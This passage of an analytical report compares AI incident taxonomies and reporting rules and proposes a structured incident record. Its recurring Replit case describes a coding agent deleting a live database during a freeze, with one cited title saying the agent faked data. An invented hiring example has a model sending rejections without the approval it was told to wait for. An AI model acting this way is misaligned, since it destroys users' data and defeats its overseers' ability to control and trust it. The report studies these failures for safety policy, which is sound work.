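Supporters of a broad legal definition argue that it is harder to evade and lasts longer. If a law covered only neural networks, a company could avoid it by switching to another technique, and lawmakers would have to amend it with each new invention. The EU definition doesn't name a technique, and it covers language agents, which few people used when the Act passed. Sidhu and colleagues' warning about categories based on technology supports this approach.

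But even a broad definition leaves some systems out, and companies can switch to those. A lender could replace its credit model with a simple regression or a set of human-written rules and then argue that it no longer uses AI, though applicants might be no better off. A rule covering every credit decision made with software would close this gap, because it would apply whatever kind of software the lender used.

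Definitions based on use also have weaknesses. Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is what its provider states in documents such as instructions and sales materials, so a provider has some freedom to describe its product in a way that avoids the high-risk list. The 2026 amendment extended this approach to safety components in products, so whether a component has a safety function now depends on the purpose its provider gives it (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Stated purposes are even less informative for general-purpose agents, because customers can find uses that the provider never mentioned. The Act partly addresses this by treating a company that repurposes such a system for a high-risk use as its provider.

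Lists of uses also go out of date. The original Act had no specific ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent. The EU added one in 2026, and it took effect on December 2, more than two years after the Act entered into force. The EU didn't need to change the definition of AI, which already covered image generators.

Thresholds based on capability suit general-purpose models because regulators do not have to predict every use. But regulators need something they can measure, such as the computation used in training, and this becomes a poorer guide to what a model can do as training becomes more efficient. Capability thresholds also do not cover older systems that can still cause harm, such as a face-matching program that leads police to arrest the wrong person.

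The AI Act already combines all three approaches, which seems better for incident reporting than choosing one. A broad definition keeps new kinds of system from falling outside the law, while lists of uses and capability thresholds determine who has to report. However, the reports will describe only the systems covered by those lists and thresholds. If the number of reported serious incidents rises in 2028, part of the increase will come from the medical devices and other products that join the high-risk category that August.

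## Do existing incident taxonomies keep system types apart?

An incident taxonomy is a fixed set of categories for labeling incidents. Some taxonomies separate system types fairly well, but people have applied them to only a small share of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, mostly those involving older kinds of system. The taxonomy with the widest coverage in that database classifies incidents by harm and by a few very broad features of the cause. Its causal categories don't distinguish a wrongful arrest from the deletion of a company's data.

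### Observable features and underlying factors

A taxonomy can sort incidents by harm (a company lost money), by cause (the software had access it didn't need) or by system (a language agent). *Why We Need to Know More*, by Turri and Dzombak, makes a related distinction between "phenotypical" categories, which cover what an observer can see, and "genotypical" ones, which cover underlying factors. The country, the industry and the harm are usually observable, while an outdated photo or a missing permission check is an underlying factor. The type of system is often observable too, and knowing it narrows the possible causes without identifying one.

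In 2022, Turri and Dzombak compared the fields of three public databases, including the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They found that the fields tended to cover an incident's location and sector but not its cause. They accept observable categories, and their model is a US aviation system that collects confidential reports from pilots, mechanics and others. Careful descriptions of what people saw help that system's analysts find underlying causes.

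They also argue that AI failures tend to be specific to one system and setting, whereas failures in older industries often come from a faulty part that many machines share. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because many chatbots and agents now share a language model. Sorting incidents only by product could hide a flaw that these systems have in common.

### Sorting by harm

*Adding structure to AI Harm* presents a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and adapts it to the AI Incident Database. An AI harm must have four elements: an entity, a harm to that entity, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behavior. In the Replit case, the entity is SaaStr, the harm is the loss of its data, the system is the coding agent, and the link is the commands the agent ran. The framework distinguishes tangible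 harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination.

CSET's annotators also labeled incidents by sector, but sector is a poor guide to the type of system. The largest sector in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* is information and communication, with 82 incidents, and it could include feeds, chatbots and search engines.

MIT's domain taxonomy, which comes from a catalog of AI risks, has seven domains divided into 24 subdomains, some of them very broad. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 193 incidents under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, a subdomain that covers impersonation for money, humiliating sexual images and plagiarism. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice would therefore get the same label as a student's plagiarism with a chatbot. The largest subdomain, with 253 incidents, is "lack of capability or robustness",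 which could apply to any type of system.

The labels can also change after an incident enters the database. In March 2025, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page listed 270 incidents under the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations. By July 2026 it listed 261, although the database had grown. At least nine incidents must have left that domain, probably because someone relabeled them. Incidents under malicious actors and misuse rose from 157 to 283 over the same period, but relabeling could account for some of that increase.

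### Sorting by cause

MIT also has a causal taxonomy with three fields: who or what caused the harm (AI, a human or other), whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. Of the 988 incidents with these labels in the AI Incident Database, 699 have AI as the cause, 560 are unintentional and 958 occurred after deployment. At least 241 incidents must have all three of these labels:

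699 + 560 + 958 − 2 × 988 = 241

The true number could be as high as 560. Within this group, a reader can't tell a car crash from a false face match by the causal labels.

MIT designed the taxonomy to classify descriptions of risk, and its first field records whatever a source presents as the main cause, so the label depends partly on how journalists tell the story. One of the five news reports attached to the Replit incident has a headline beginning "AI goes rogue", which makes "AI" an easy choice even though the platform's design also contributed.

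CSET's first taxonomy, from 2021, has more informative causal categories. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes three:

- Specification: the system's behavior didn't match what its designer or operator wanted.
- Robustness: the system became unsafe because of its environment or inputs.
- Assurance: people couldn't adequately monitor or control the system.

The most detailed causal scheme is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed for news reports that contain few technical details. An annotator works through four steps:

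1. Identify the system's goal from the reports.
2. Look up earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal.
3. Use those incidents and technical knowledge to infer how the system worked.
4. Look up incidents with similar methods and infer the likely technical causes.

As an example, Pittaras and McGregor classify a case in which Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. They list translation as the system's goal and a neural network as one of its methods. The causes they infer are too little training data and distributional bias, which roughly means that the data was a skewed sample of the language.

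Annotators mark each label as "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they think it is likely. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Each incident had 3.8 technical causes on average, so an investigator would still have to work out which ones mattered.

GMF annotators infer the causes of a new incident partly from the labels on earlier incidents with the same goal. If the first few face recognition cases are labeled "distributional bias", later ones are more likely to get that label too. GMF labels are therefore weak evidence that systems of the same type fail in the same way, because annotators partly assume this when they assign the labels.

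### Sorting by system

GMF's goals come closest to a list of system types. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page shows 37 incidents with autonomous driving as a known goal, 24 with face recognition, 18 with chatbots and 16 with content recommendation. Code generation appears in one incident, as a potential goal.

CSET's first taxonomy also has a field for what the system does, with options for perception (sensing the environment), cognition (making decisions) and action (carrying them out). Annotators used these labels 203 times for about 100 incidents, an average of about two per system. A robotaxi does all three, and an agent that reads a database and deletes it arguably does too, so both could get the same labels.

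The OECD monitor's task labels, which follow the OECD's 2025 reporting framework, separate face recognition from recommender systems but are much worse at separating agents from chatbots. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) and *Google Gemini AI Generates Biased and Offensive Outputs* (2024) have the same two task labels, "content generation" and "interaction support/chatbots". Someone who searched by task for incidents like the Replit deletion would also find the Gemini incident, in which a chatbot produced offensive content.

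The autonomy field could separate these two cases, because the Replit agent executed commands while Gemini only produced output. But the Replit record has no autonomy level. The monitor does use the field elsewhere, as when the OECD labeled Tesla's plan for European robotaxis "high-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop)".

### How much of the database has labels?

None of these taxonomies covers the whole AI Incident Database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The table compares the number of labeled incidents with the database's total of 1,460 in mid-2026.

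| Taxonomy | Who assigns the labels | Labeled incidents | Share of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, first version | CSET staff and students | About 100 | 7% |
| CSET, second version | Two CSET annotators per incident | Nearly 300 | About 20% |
| GMF | Technical experts | 188 (in 2024) | 13% |
| MIT | A language model | 988 | 68% |

The database's own MIT page lacks the purpose label from MIT's separate incident tracker, although that label is the one closest to system type.

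Label coverage is worst for the newest systems. CSET stopped labeling incidents in June 2024, before agents became common. Williams's arrest in Detroit has labels from all four taxonomies in the table, while the Replit deletion has only MIT's. The extra labels are less useful for the arrest, since extensive press coverage and a lawsuit had already explained it.

One expert could label the remaining 1,272 incidents with GMF in about 64 to 106 hours if the right categories already existed. Pittaras and McGregor report that labeling takes three to five minutes per incident in that case. Incidents that need new categories take 20 to 30 minutes each, and many agent incidents would probably need them.

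### Three incidents under every scheme

One way to test the taxonomies is to apply them to three very different incidents: Williams's arrest, the loss of traffic at Turkish news sites, and the Replit deletion. In the table, "P" marks a label from a published record. The other labels are illustrative applications of each scheme's definitions to the known facts, and no database has assigned them.

| Scheme and field | Williams's arrest | Turkish news sites | Replit deletion |
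|---|---|---|---|
| CSET 1: cause | Specification, assurance (P) | Unclear | Specification, assurance |
| CSET 1: autonomy | High (P) | High | High |
| CSET 2: harm | Intangible | Tangible | Tangible |
| CSET 2: sector | Law enforcement | Information and communication | Information and communication |
| CSET 2: autonomy | Level 3 (a human decides) | Level 1 (no human oversight) | Level 1 (no human oversight) |
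| GMF: goal | Face recognition (P) | Content recommendation | Code generation |
| GMF: technical cause | Generalization failure (potential) | None | Unsafe exposure or access (potential) |
| MIT: cause | AI, unintentional, after deployment (P) | Human, unintentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, after deployment (P) |
| MIT: subdomain | Unequal performance across groups (P) | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | Lack of capability or robustness (P) |
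| OECD: task | Recognition/object detection | Recommenders | Content generation, interaction support/chatbots (P) |
| OECD: autonomy | Lowest | Highest | Highest |

The arrest and the database deletion have the same published labels under MIT's causal taxonomy. They also match under CSET's first taxonomy if the illustrative labels are right. Under CSET's second taxonomy, the Turkish case matches the deletion instead. GMF's goals, the OECD's tasks and MIT's subdomains separate all three cases, though MIT's subdomains do so mostly by describing the harm or the kind of failure.

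These three cases are easy to keep apart because they have so little in common. A harder test of a taxonomy is whether incidents with the same label involved similar failures. The OECD's taxonomy fails this test for Gemini and Replit, which share a label but failed in different ways.

The codes contain very little about how any of the three failures happened. For Williams, they record that a public body used face recognition on camera footage and that something went wrong, but they omit the match to an expired license photo and everything the police did afterwards. MIT's label of unequal performance may mislead, because one false match can't show that software works worse for one group. The blurry footage could have caused a false match for anyone.

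Williams's record in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 74*, also contains a contradiction. It lists the autonomy level as "High", which means that no human took part in carrying out the action. But police officers made the arrest, and the same record lists the system as "AI-enabled decision support systems". By CSET's definitions, the level should be "Low". Someone using the autonomy field to study autonomous systems would wrongly include this case. The GMF label is correct, but the passage quoted to support it describes a phone call from the police and doesn't mention face recognition.

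The OECD monitor labels the task in a different Detroit arrest, that of LaDonna Crutchfield, as "recognition/object detection". OECD's *Faulty AI Facial Recognition Leads to Wrongful Arrest in Detroit* (2025) mentions that the police deny using face recognition in her case. The task label has no way to mark that doubt, whereas a GMF annotator could have marked face recognition as "potential".

The right label for the Turkish case depends on facts that only Google has. If the ranking system lowered independent outlets for reasons its engineers hadn't foreseen, "AI" might be a better label for the cause than "human". If someone deliberately favored pro-government outlets, which Google denies, the MIT subdomain that covers automated censorship would fit best. The coder has to guess the cause before choosing a label, so a reader can't use the label to discover the cause.

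The codes for the Replit incident show that generative software failed unintentionally, but not that it deleted anything. "Unsafe exposure or access" is the closest match, but a reader still couldn't tell from the codes that testing and live data shared a database, or that nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

Better information about the type of system appears outside the taxonomies. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* lists "Replit AI agent", "LLM-integrated code assistant" and "AI agent systems" among the systems involved. An editor linked the record to an incident in which Google's Gemini coding tool deleted a user's files, but the site's automatic text matching suggested incidents involving a security robot that fell into a fountain and a chess channel that YouTube banned by mistake. A link to one similar failure is probably more useful to an engineer than any of the labels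 in the table.

### Do coders agree?

A label is only useful if different people would apply it to the same incidents. Most of these schemes have no published figure for how often they do. The exception is MIT's comparison of its language model with human experts. For the second version of CSET's scheme, two CSET annotators independently labeled each incident, and colleagues reviewed the results. CSET's charts don't include an agreement rate, but outsiders could calculate one because the AI Incident Database lists each annotator's labels separately, under names such as *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. Pittaras and McGregor don't report an agreement rate for GMF either.

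A high rate of agreement between coders can be misleading when most incidents have the same label. In MIT's timing field, 97% of incidents are "post-deployment", so two coders who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree about 94% of the time. In the intent field, where the labels are more evenly split, they would agree about 50% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

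κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders agreed on 95% of incidents in each field, kappa would be 0.90 for intent but only about 0.15 for timing. A single agreement rate for a whole taxonomy could therefore hide fields where coders agree only slightly more often than chance would predict.

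Agreement between coders also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two careful coders who read the same news story may both conclude that "AI" caused the Replit deletion, because the story left out the shared database.

### A taxonomy of responses

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) shows that incidents can also be sorted by what people did about them. The study collected 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the actions described in each article and found at least one in 6,893 of them. The model then proposed categories for batches of these actions.

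The researchers compared the proposals with an existing MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of safety measure, which came from published frameworks rather than real incidents. They added nine kinds it lacked, such as restricting a feature, going to court, paying compensation and denying responsibility. The model then labeled each article with up to five of the 32 kinds, producing 23,994 labels.

Popchanovska and colleagues report a 67% increase in the taxonomy's coverage, which is the 9,629 labels in the new categories divided by the 14,365 in the old ones. They added 9 categories to the original 23, a 39% increase, and the new categories account for 40% of all labels. By any of these measures, the old taxonomy left out a lot of what people do after an incident. But labels are counted per article, so an incident with 20 articles can count 20 times as much as an incident with one.

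The researchers checked 300 labeled articles by hand and judged accuracy by whether they agreed among themselves. Different prompts changed each category's share of the labels by only 1 to 3%, so the totals are stable, but individual labels could still change in ways that cancel out.

Popchanovska and colleagues didn't test whether any response prevented a repeat, so despite its title, the study doesn't show what works. Some of the responses aren't remedies. Google's denial that it targets Turkish outlets, for example, would count as a "denial and defensive-based action". Detroit's settlement with Williams would count as a court intervention, and Replit's separation of its databases would probably count as a technical control.

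The study also has no breakdown by type of system, so it can't show which remedies suit which type. Researchers could add one by combining the response labels with GMF's goals or the OECD's tasks. They might find that face recognition leads to more lawsuits and chatbots to more feature restrictions. But this would show only how people tend to respond, which also depends on who was harmed and whether they can sue.

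### How categories age

Sidhu and colleagues' warning about technology categories applies most directly to GMF's methods. A closed list from before 2017, when the transformer appeared, might include convolutional networks (common in image recognition) and regression, but it would have no category for ChatGPT. As chatbots, image generators and agents spread, most new incidents would go under "other", whichever type of system was involved.

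Adding "transformer" to the list would only partly fix this. Chatbots and coding agents both use transformers, so the new category would soon be almost as uninformative as "other". The label "machine learning", the most common technology tag in CSET's first taxonomy, has already become similarly uninformative because it now describes nearly every system in the news.

Categories based on what a system does should last longer. "Face recognition", for example, meant the same thing before and after developers adopted neural networks. These categories can still go out of date when systems start doing new things, as the OECD's labels for Replit show.

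GMF avoids a large "other" category by letting annotators create labels as needed, but similar labels can accumulate. Its five most common goals include both "content recommendation" (16 incidents) and "automated content curation" (15 incidents). Someone studying recommender systems who searched for only one of these could miss many relevant cases.

Revising a fixed list of categories also makes incidents harder to compare across years. If a database introduced an "agent" category in 2026 and left older records alone, agent incidents would seem to have begun that year. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an open problem to keep categories meaningful without breaking these comparisons. Relabeling old records with a language model would help if the database also kept the old labels so that people could reproduce earlier results.

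### Using several taxonomies at once

The main reply to these criticisms is that no single taxonomy has to do everything. McGregor (2021) explains in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* that the AI Incident Database supports several taxonomies because reasonable people can classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues also think multiple taxonomies can be useful, since people can use them to answer different questions. Conflicting legal definitions cause more trouble, because a company needs to know which incidents it must report.

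This reply is good in principle. If every record had a GMF goal, an MIT subdomain and an OECD autonomy level, a bank could search for cases where loan-scoring software discriminated and no human reviewed the decision, even though each taxonomy is too broad on its own. The database could also replace an outdated scheme without changing the others.

At present, though, a search that combined GMF with any other scheme would miss most of the database, because it could cover at most the 188 incidents with GMF labels, or 13% of the total. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sensibly prefers new taxonomies whose creators will maintain them and keep applying them to new incidents, and ideally ones that people can map to other major taxonomies. CSET no longer applies its second taxonomy to new incidents.

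Additional taxonomies also can't supply facts that the original sources lack. If five coders label the same short news story under five schemes, they add no new evidence about what happened. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* argues that preventing harm requires a better understanding of how AI use leads to it in practice. For the Turkish news sites, that understanding would require Google's traffic and ranking data.

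## What should an incident record contain?

A better incident record would include the facts that extra labels can't supply. Those facts differ by type of system, and US road safety rules already reflect this.

### The US crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required certain companies to report crashes involving two kinds of driving automation. A driver assistance system (Level 2) can steer and control the car's speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all of the driving in at least some conditions. NHTSA publishes a separate data file for each kind, and a third for crashes where the company didn't report which kind was on.

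Earlier reports about possible defects didn't identify which vehicles had either kind of system, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Manufacturers sent these reports only once a quarter, and only when someone alleged a defect.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) contains the current rules. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A company therefore can't omit a crash because the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The rules cover more of the crashes that involve automated driving:

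| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle that needs towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or hit something | No report | Report the next month |

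The separate files showed differences that a combined count would have hidden. By May 15, 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and, according to NHTSA, 130 involving automated driving. Traffic Technology Today reports that 108 of the 130 caused no injuries and one caused serious injuries. For driver assistance, NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) counts 11 crashes with serious injuries or deaths among the 98 whose severity was known. Combining the two groups gives 12 known serious or fatal crashes out of 522, or 2.3%, which describes neither group well.

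The difference doesn't show that automated driving is safer, because companies had to report even minor crashes with automated driving and didn't know the severity of three-quarters of the driver-assistance crashes. Automated vehicles tend to record and transmit detailed data, while the maker of a privately owned car may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA kept the two types apart, so readers could see that the driver-assistance records were much less complete.

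Reporting rules also affect which type seems to crash more. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports of automated-driving crashes a year and 3,704 of driver-assistance crashes, so automated driving would make up 59% of the total. That share would be 43% without the minor crashes that only automated-driving companies must report.

Researchers can also use the separate files to study questions that apply to only one type of system. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorted 1,493 automated-driving crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and how it crashed. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation* (Espeland, 2026) examined problems that arise when people supervise the system, and warned that these statistics don't support any claims about safety.

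The order has several weaknesses that an AI incident record should avoid. Companies have sometimes put crashes in the wrong category. They don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so crash rate estimates depend on guesses about mileage. They can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in suitable conditions, and the description of the crash.

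These redactions can remove the most useful information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on, but Tesla redacted why the cars were stationary. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) also questions how much the public can learn from redacted records. Even so, IIHS, a research group funded by insurers, points out that the order is the only national crash-reporting requirement for these vehicles. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports extending it for three years.

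### Lessons from aviation, cybersecurity and medicine

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

Aviation's system for learning from incidents is the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Turri and Dzombak use as a model. It also accepts reports of near misses. NASA runs it because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes names from the reports, which the aviation regulator usually can't use to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and some contained information that no other source had.

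We can't calculate a harm rate from these reports, however, because reporting is voluntary and nobody knows what share of mistakes people report. If reports of runway mix-ups double, pilots may simply have become more willing to report them.

Incident counts are much more useful when someone has measured the share of incidents they capture. Wei and Heim report that Dolbeer estimated the regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If those systems held 9,100 collisions, the true number would be about 10,000.

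Aviation's success may also be hard to copy. NASA runs a similar system for railroads, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim warn that AI companies may be reluctant too, since they compete with one another and share little technical information.

Cybersecurity has a good way to separate particular flaws from their general causes. One public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, gives each known flaw in a product its own number. A second, the Common Weakness Enumeration, describes the kinds of mistake behind such flaws. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 has one entry in the first list. The mistake behind it, reading past the end of a block of memory, belongs in the second because many other flaws involve the same mistake. An engineer can fix the bug and then look for the same mistake elsewhere.

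Turri and Dzombak also suggest the vulnerability list as a precedent for AI because it gives analysts a common language. A list of weaknesses could be even more useful. In the database deletions at Replit and PocketOS, for example, an agent could delete live data without approval from outside the conversation, so the list would link both incidents to that weakness. Engineers can often patch a software flaw completely, but AI failures are probabilistic, as Wei and Heim note. A developer who claims to have fixed one should therefore show that it now happens less often.

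Mandatory reporting has limits for medical devices. Manufacturers submit about 90% of the reports in the US regulator's central database because the law requires them to, according to an analysis by Rajan, Kramer and Kesselheim that Wei and Heim cite. The doctors and patients who see the harm submit far fewer.

Software failures are also harder to describe than broken parts. Suppose a program that flags suspicious scans misses a tumor. The doctor who finds the tumor a year later may not know which version of the program read the scan or what threshold it used. If the maker had stated that the program misses 5% of tumors, it may not have malfunctioned. A form with a field only for what broke would suit this case badly, because an investigator would want to know whether the program now misses more than 5% of tumors, and whether it misses a larger share in some groups of patients than in others.

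### A short core and a module for each function

These examples suggest a record with a short core for every incident, plus a module for whatever the system was doing when the harm occurred. The core would contain:

- what happened, when, and who noticed
- who suffered harm, and what kind
- the product, the underlying model, their versions and any recent changes
- the function or functions the system performed
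- what people did with the output, and whether they could have stopped the harm
- how much people used the system in a stated period
- suspected weaknesses, with links to earlier incidents that had the same ones

The function field describes what the system did in this event, whatever name the company uses to sell it. It determines which of these modules the reporter fills in:

| Function | Extra fields | Unit of exposure |
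|---|---|---|
| Classify | Score, threshold and error rates for different groups | Cases scored |
| Rank | Ranking objective, affected population and a comparison group | People who saw the ranking |
| Generate | Request, output and the safeguards that let it through | Outputs |
| Converse | Full conversation and the safeguards in use | Conversations |
| Act | Permissions, tools, approvals and a log of actions | Tasks |
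| Drive | Level of automation, whether it was on, and road conditions | Miles |

A template by Sidhu and colleagues already has several of these features. Reporters can update a record as they learn more and describe each system separately. The template also distinguishes a system's intended use from its actual use. But its list of intended uses mixes functions, such as content generation, with areas of work, such as hiring. The template includes the number of people an incident affected but not the number who used the system without harm, so nobody could calculate a harm rate from it.

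Sidhu and colleagues also have reporters mark some answers as "known", "estimated" or "unknown". Every important field should have one of these marks, along with the source of the information. An editor working from a news story could then mark a classifier's threshold as "unknown", whereas a blank field could also mean that the system had no threshold. Marking a cause as "estimated" would warn readers that it might change, as it did for Anthropic's security tests.

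Some companies will consider their usage figures trade secrets. They could give a range instead, such as 1 million to 10 million conversations a month. This would leave the harm rate uncertain by a factor of 10, but would still be far better than having no denominator.

Companies could fill in some of the core automatically. Turri and Dzombak point out that existing databases don't link incident records to public registers of AI systems in use. With that link, a reporter could select a system from the register and import its details. They also recommend longer timelines for AI than other industries use, because retraining a model or changing its data can cause a failure long before anyone notices.

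### A hiring example

An invented example shows how the record would work for a system with several functions. A retailer uses a language model to screen job applicants. The model reads each application, scores it from 0 to 100, and writes and emails a rejection to anyone who scores below 60. Recruiters have told the model to wait for their approval before sending rejections, but the software does not enforce this.

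On March 2 the retailer adds an instruction to prefer applicants with continuous recent experience. By March 31 the system has scored 3,000 applications and sent 2,110 rejections without approval. One rejected applicant, who took a year of parental leave, complains. Recruiters then reread all 3,000 applications and decide that 1,000 applicants were qualified. The system rejected 150 of the 500 qualified women (30%) and 60 of the 500 qualified men (12%).

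| Field | Entry | Evidence status |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Software rejected 210 qualified applicants between March 2 and 31 | Estimated |
| Harm | Lost job opportunities and possible sex discrimination | Estimated |
| System | Name and version of the product and model; new instruction on March 2 | Known |
| Functions | Classify (main) and act (contributing) | Known |
| Human role | Recruiters expected to approve rejections but never saw them | Known |
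| Classify: threshold | 60 out of 100 | Known |
| Classify: group error rates | Rejected 30% of qualified women and 12% of qualified men | Estimated |
| Classify: exposure | 3,000 applications | Known |
| Act: permissions and tools | Could send email without approval | Known |
| Act: log | 2,110 rejections sent, none with approval | Known |
| Act: exposure | 3,000 tasks, one for each application | Known |
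| Weakness 1 | An instruction that puts people with career breaks at a disadvantage | Estimated |
| Weakness 2 | An approval rule that the software doesn't enforce | Known |

The number of wrong rejections is an estimate because it depends on the recruiters' judgment of who was qualified. The first weakness is also an estimate, but the retailer could test it by removing the new instruction and scoring the same applications again. If the error rate for women fell to roughly the rate for men, its status could change to "known".

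Coders can decide which functions to record as modules by asking whether performing each one properly would have prevented or reduced the harm. Here, accurate scores would have prevented it, and holding the emails for approval would have given recruiters a chance to catch the mistakes. The system also generated text, but the record has no "generate" module because better-written emails wouldn't have helped the applicants.

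A single product label would lose some of this information. An investigator who saw only the label "language agent" might check the system's permissions but never compare error rates for men and women, and one who saw only "classifier" might overlook the easiest fix, a technical hold on outgoing emails.

The event should count once in the database's total and once under each function. The function counts will then add up to more than the total, so anyone who needs shares that add up to 100% should count each event only under its main function. The record should also include the counts used to calculate any harm rate, because the 210 wrong rejections are 7% of all applications but 21% of those from qualified people.

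No single company would have all the relevant facts. The applicant would probably complain to the retailer, since people usually report problems to the company they dealt with. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The retailer has the scores and emails, but the model's developer is more likely to know whether other employers have had the same problem.

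### The case for one common label

General-purpose models are one of the best arguments for keeping a single "AI" label. The model in the hiring example scores, writes and sends, and elsewhere it may rank search results or talk to customers. If it tends to obey instructions hidden in documents, the resulting incidents could be spread across all five functions, and someone who studied only one could miss the pattern. Dividing incidents by function made more sense when companies built a separate program for each task.

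Recording the underlying model in the core solves much of this problem, because a search for the model would find every incident involving it. The function still matters, since a hidden instruction could raise an applicant's score in one product and leak private files in another. But the objection will become stronger if most systems come to perform four or five functions, because coders would then tick nearly every box and the function field would be almost useless.

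Many causes also have little to do with the type of system. The investigator in Florida relied too heavily on a face match, and Jason Lemkin regretted not challenging the output of Replit's agent. Someone who read only about face recognition could easily mistake over-reliance for a problem specific to face recognition. Companies can release any type of product without testing it under realistic conditions.

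This is a strong reason to keep all AI incidents in one collection, as proposed. Each record would list weaknesses separately from functions, so a researcher could search for over-reliance across every type of system. The remedies would often still differ. For example, a police force can forbid arrests based on a match alone, while a software company can block an agent from deleting data without approval.

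The type of system may not matter to victims. A qualified applicant loses the same job whether a language model or a spreadsheet rejects the application. Courts, too, mostly need to know who was harmed and who was responsible. For compensation and punishment, this objection is largely right, and a complaint form for victims doesn't need modules. Wei and Heim's finding that learning and accountability usually need separate systems supports having such a form. But the details matter when someone has to prove what happened. The applicant would have a much stronger discrimination case with the error rates for men and women.

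Another objection is that dividing incidents by function leaves groups too small to show a trend. Modules don't solve this, but analysts can combine small groups later, whereas they can't divide a total by function if nobody recorded the functions.

Investigators can also learn from very few cases. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles. Five crashes are too few to calculate a reliable crash rate for openpilot, a driver-assistance system, but their similarity is a good reason to investigate it.

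Recording near misses could make the groups larger. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, which Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a database that accepted near misses would have far more cases to learn from. The database would have to mark near misses clearly so that they didn't inflate its count of harms.

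The most serious practical objection to a longer form is that it may discourage people from reporting. Wei and Heim cite evidence from medicine that the burden of filing reports has this effect. NHTSA expects companies to spend 19,208 hours a year on reporting, down from an earlier estimate of 31,319, partly because of its 2025 rules, which included cutting some fields from the form. Each report takes about two hours, or roughly $250 in staff time. Adding one hour to each of the 9,574 reports NHTSA expects every year would cancel about four-fifths of the reduction in hours.

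A longer form can still be worthwhile if fewer people complete it but more of their reports are useful. Suppose 1,000 people would complete a short form, and 30% of their reports would identify a cause. If a longer form raises that share to 60%, it produces more reports that identify a cause as long as more than 500 people complete it. But if the number of reports fell from 1,000 to 600, incidents would appear to have fallen by 40%. Small companies might also be the first to stop reporting, which would make the remaining records less representative.

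Reporting would be easier if a company could submit the core first and add one or two modules later, often by exporting logs it already keeps. A single place to report would also save time. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of ecological damage, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right agency. Cybersecurity reporting is much more fragmented, with at least 45 requirements from 22 federal agencies.

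A center for AI incidents could work like the National Response Center. People reporting an incident would need to know only that "AI" was involved, and staff would work out the system's function. The common label is most helpful here, since a victim often can't tell what kind of system caused the harm. It is still unclear how many reports would be lost with each extra field, and even a form completed in stages might be too long for voluntary reporting.

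### How to test the design

The easiest way to test the record is to check whether different people fill it in the same way. Two coders could independently code 200 incidents, and researchers should then calculate Cohen's kappa separately for each field. The sample should include many hybrids like the hiring system, because almost anyone can tell a robotaxi from a face search. Poor agreement on the function would make the record unusable, since the function determines which modules the coder fills in. If coders disagreed only about thresholds, the sources might be too vague.

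Coders could agree perfectly on a record that doesn't help anyone find the cause. To test whether a new record helps, researchers could take incidents with well-established causes, such as the 150 that Paul and Nandy studied. They would fill in the new record for each incident using only facts available soon after the event, and leave out the cause. One group of engineers would receive these records, and another would receive records like those in current databases. Both would try to identify the cause of each incident and suggest a fix.

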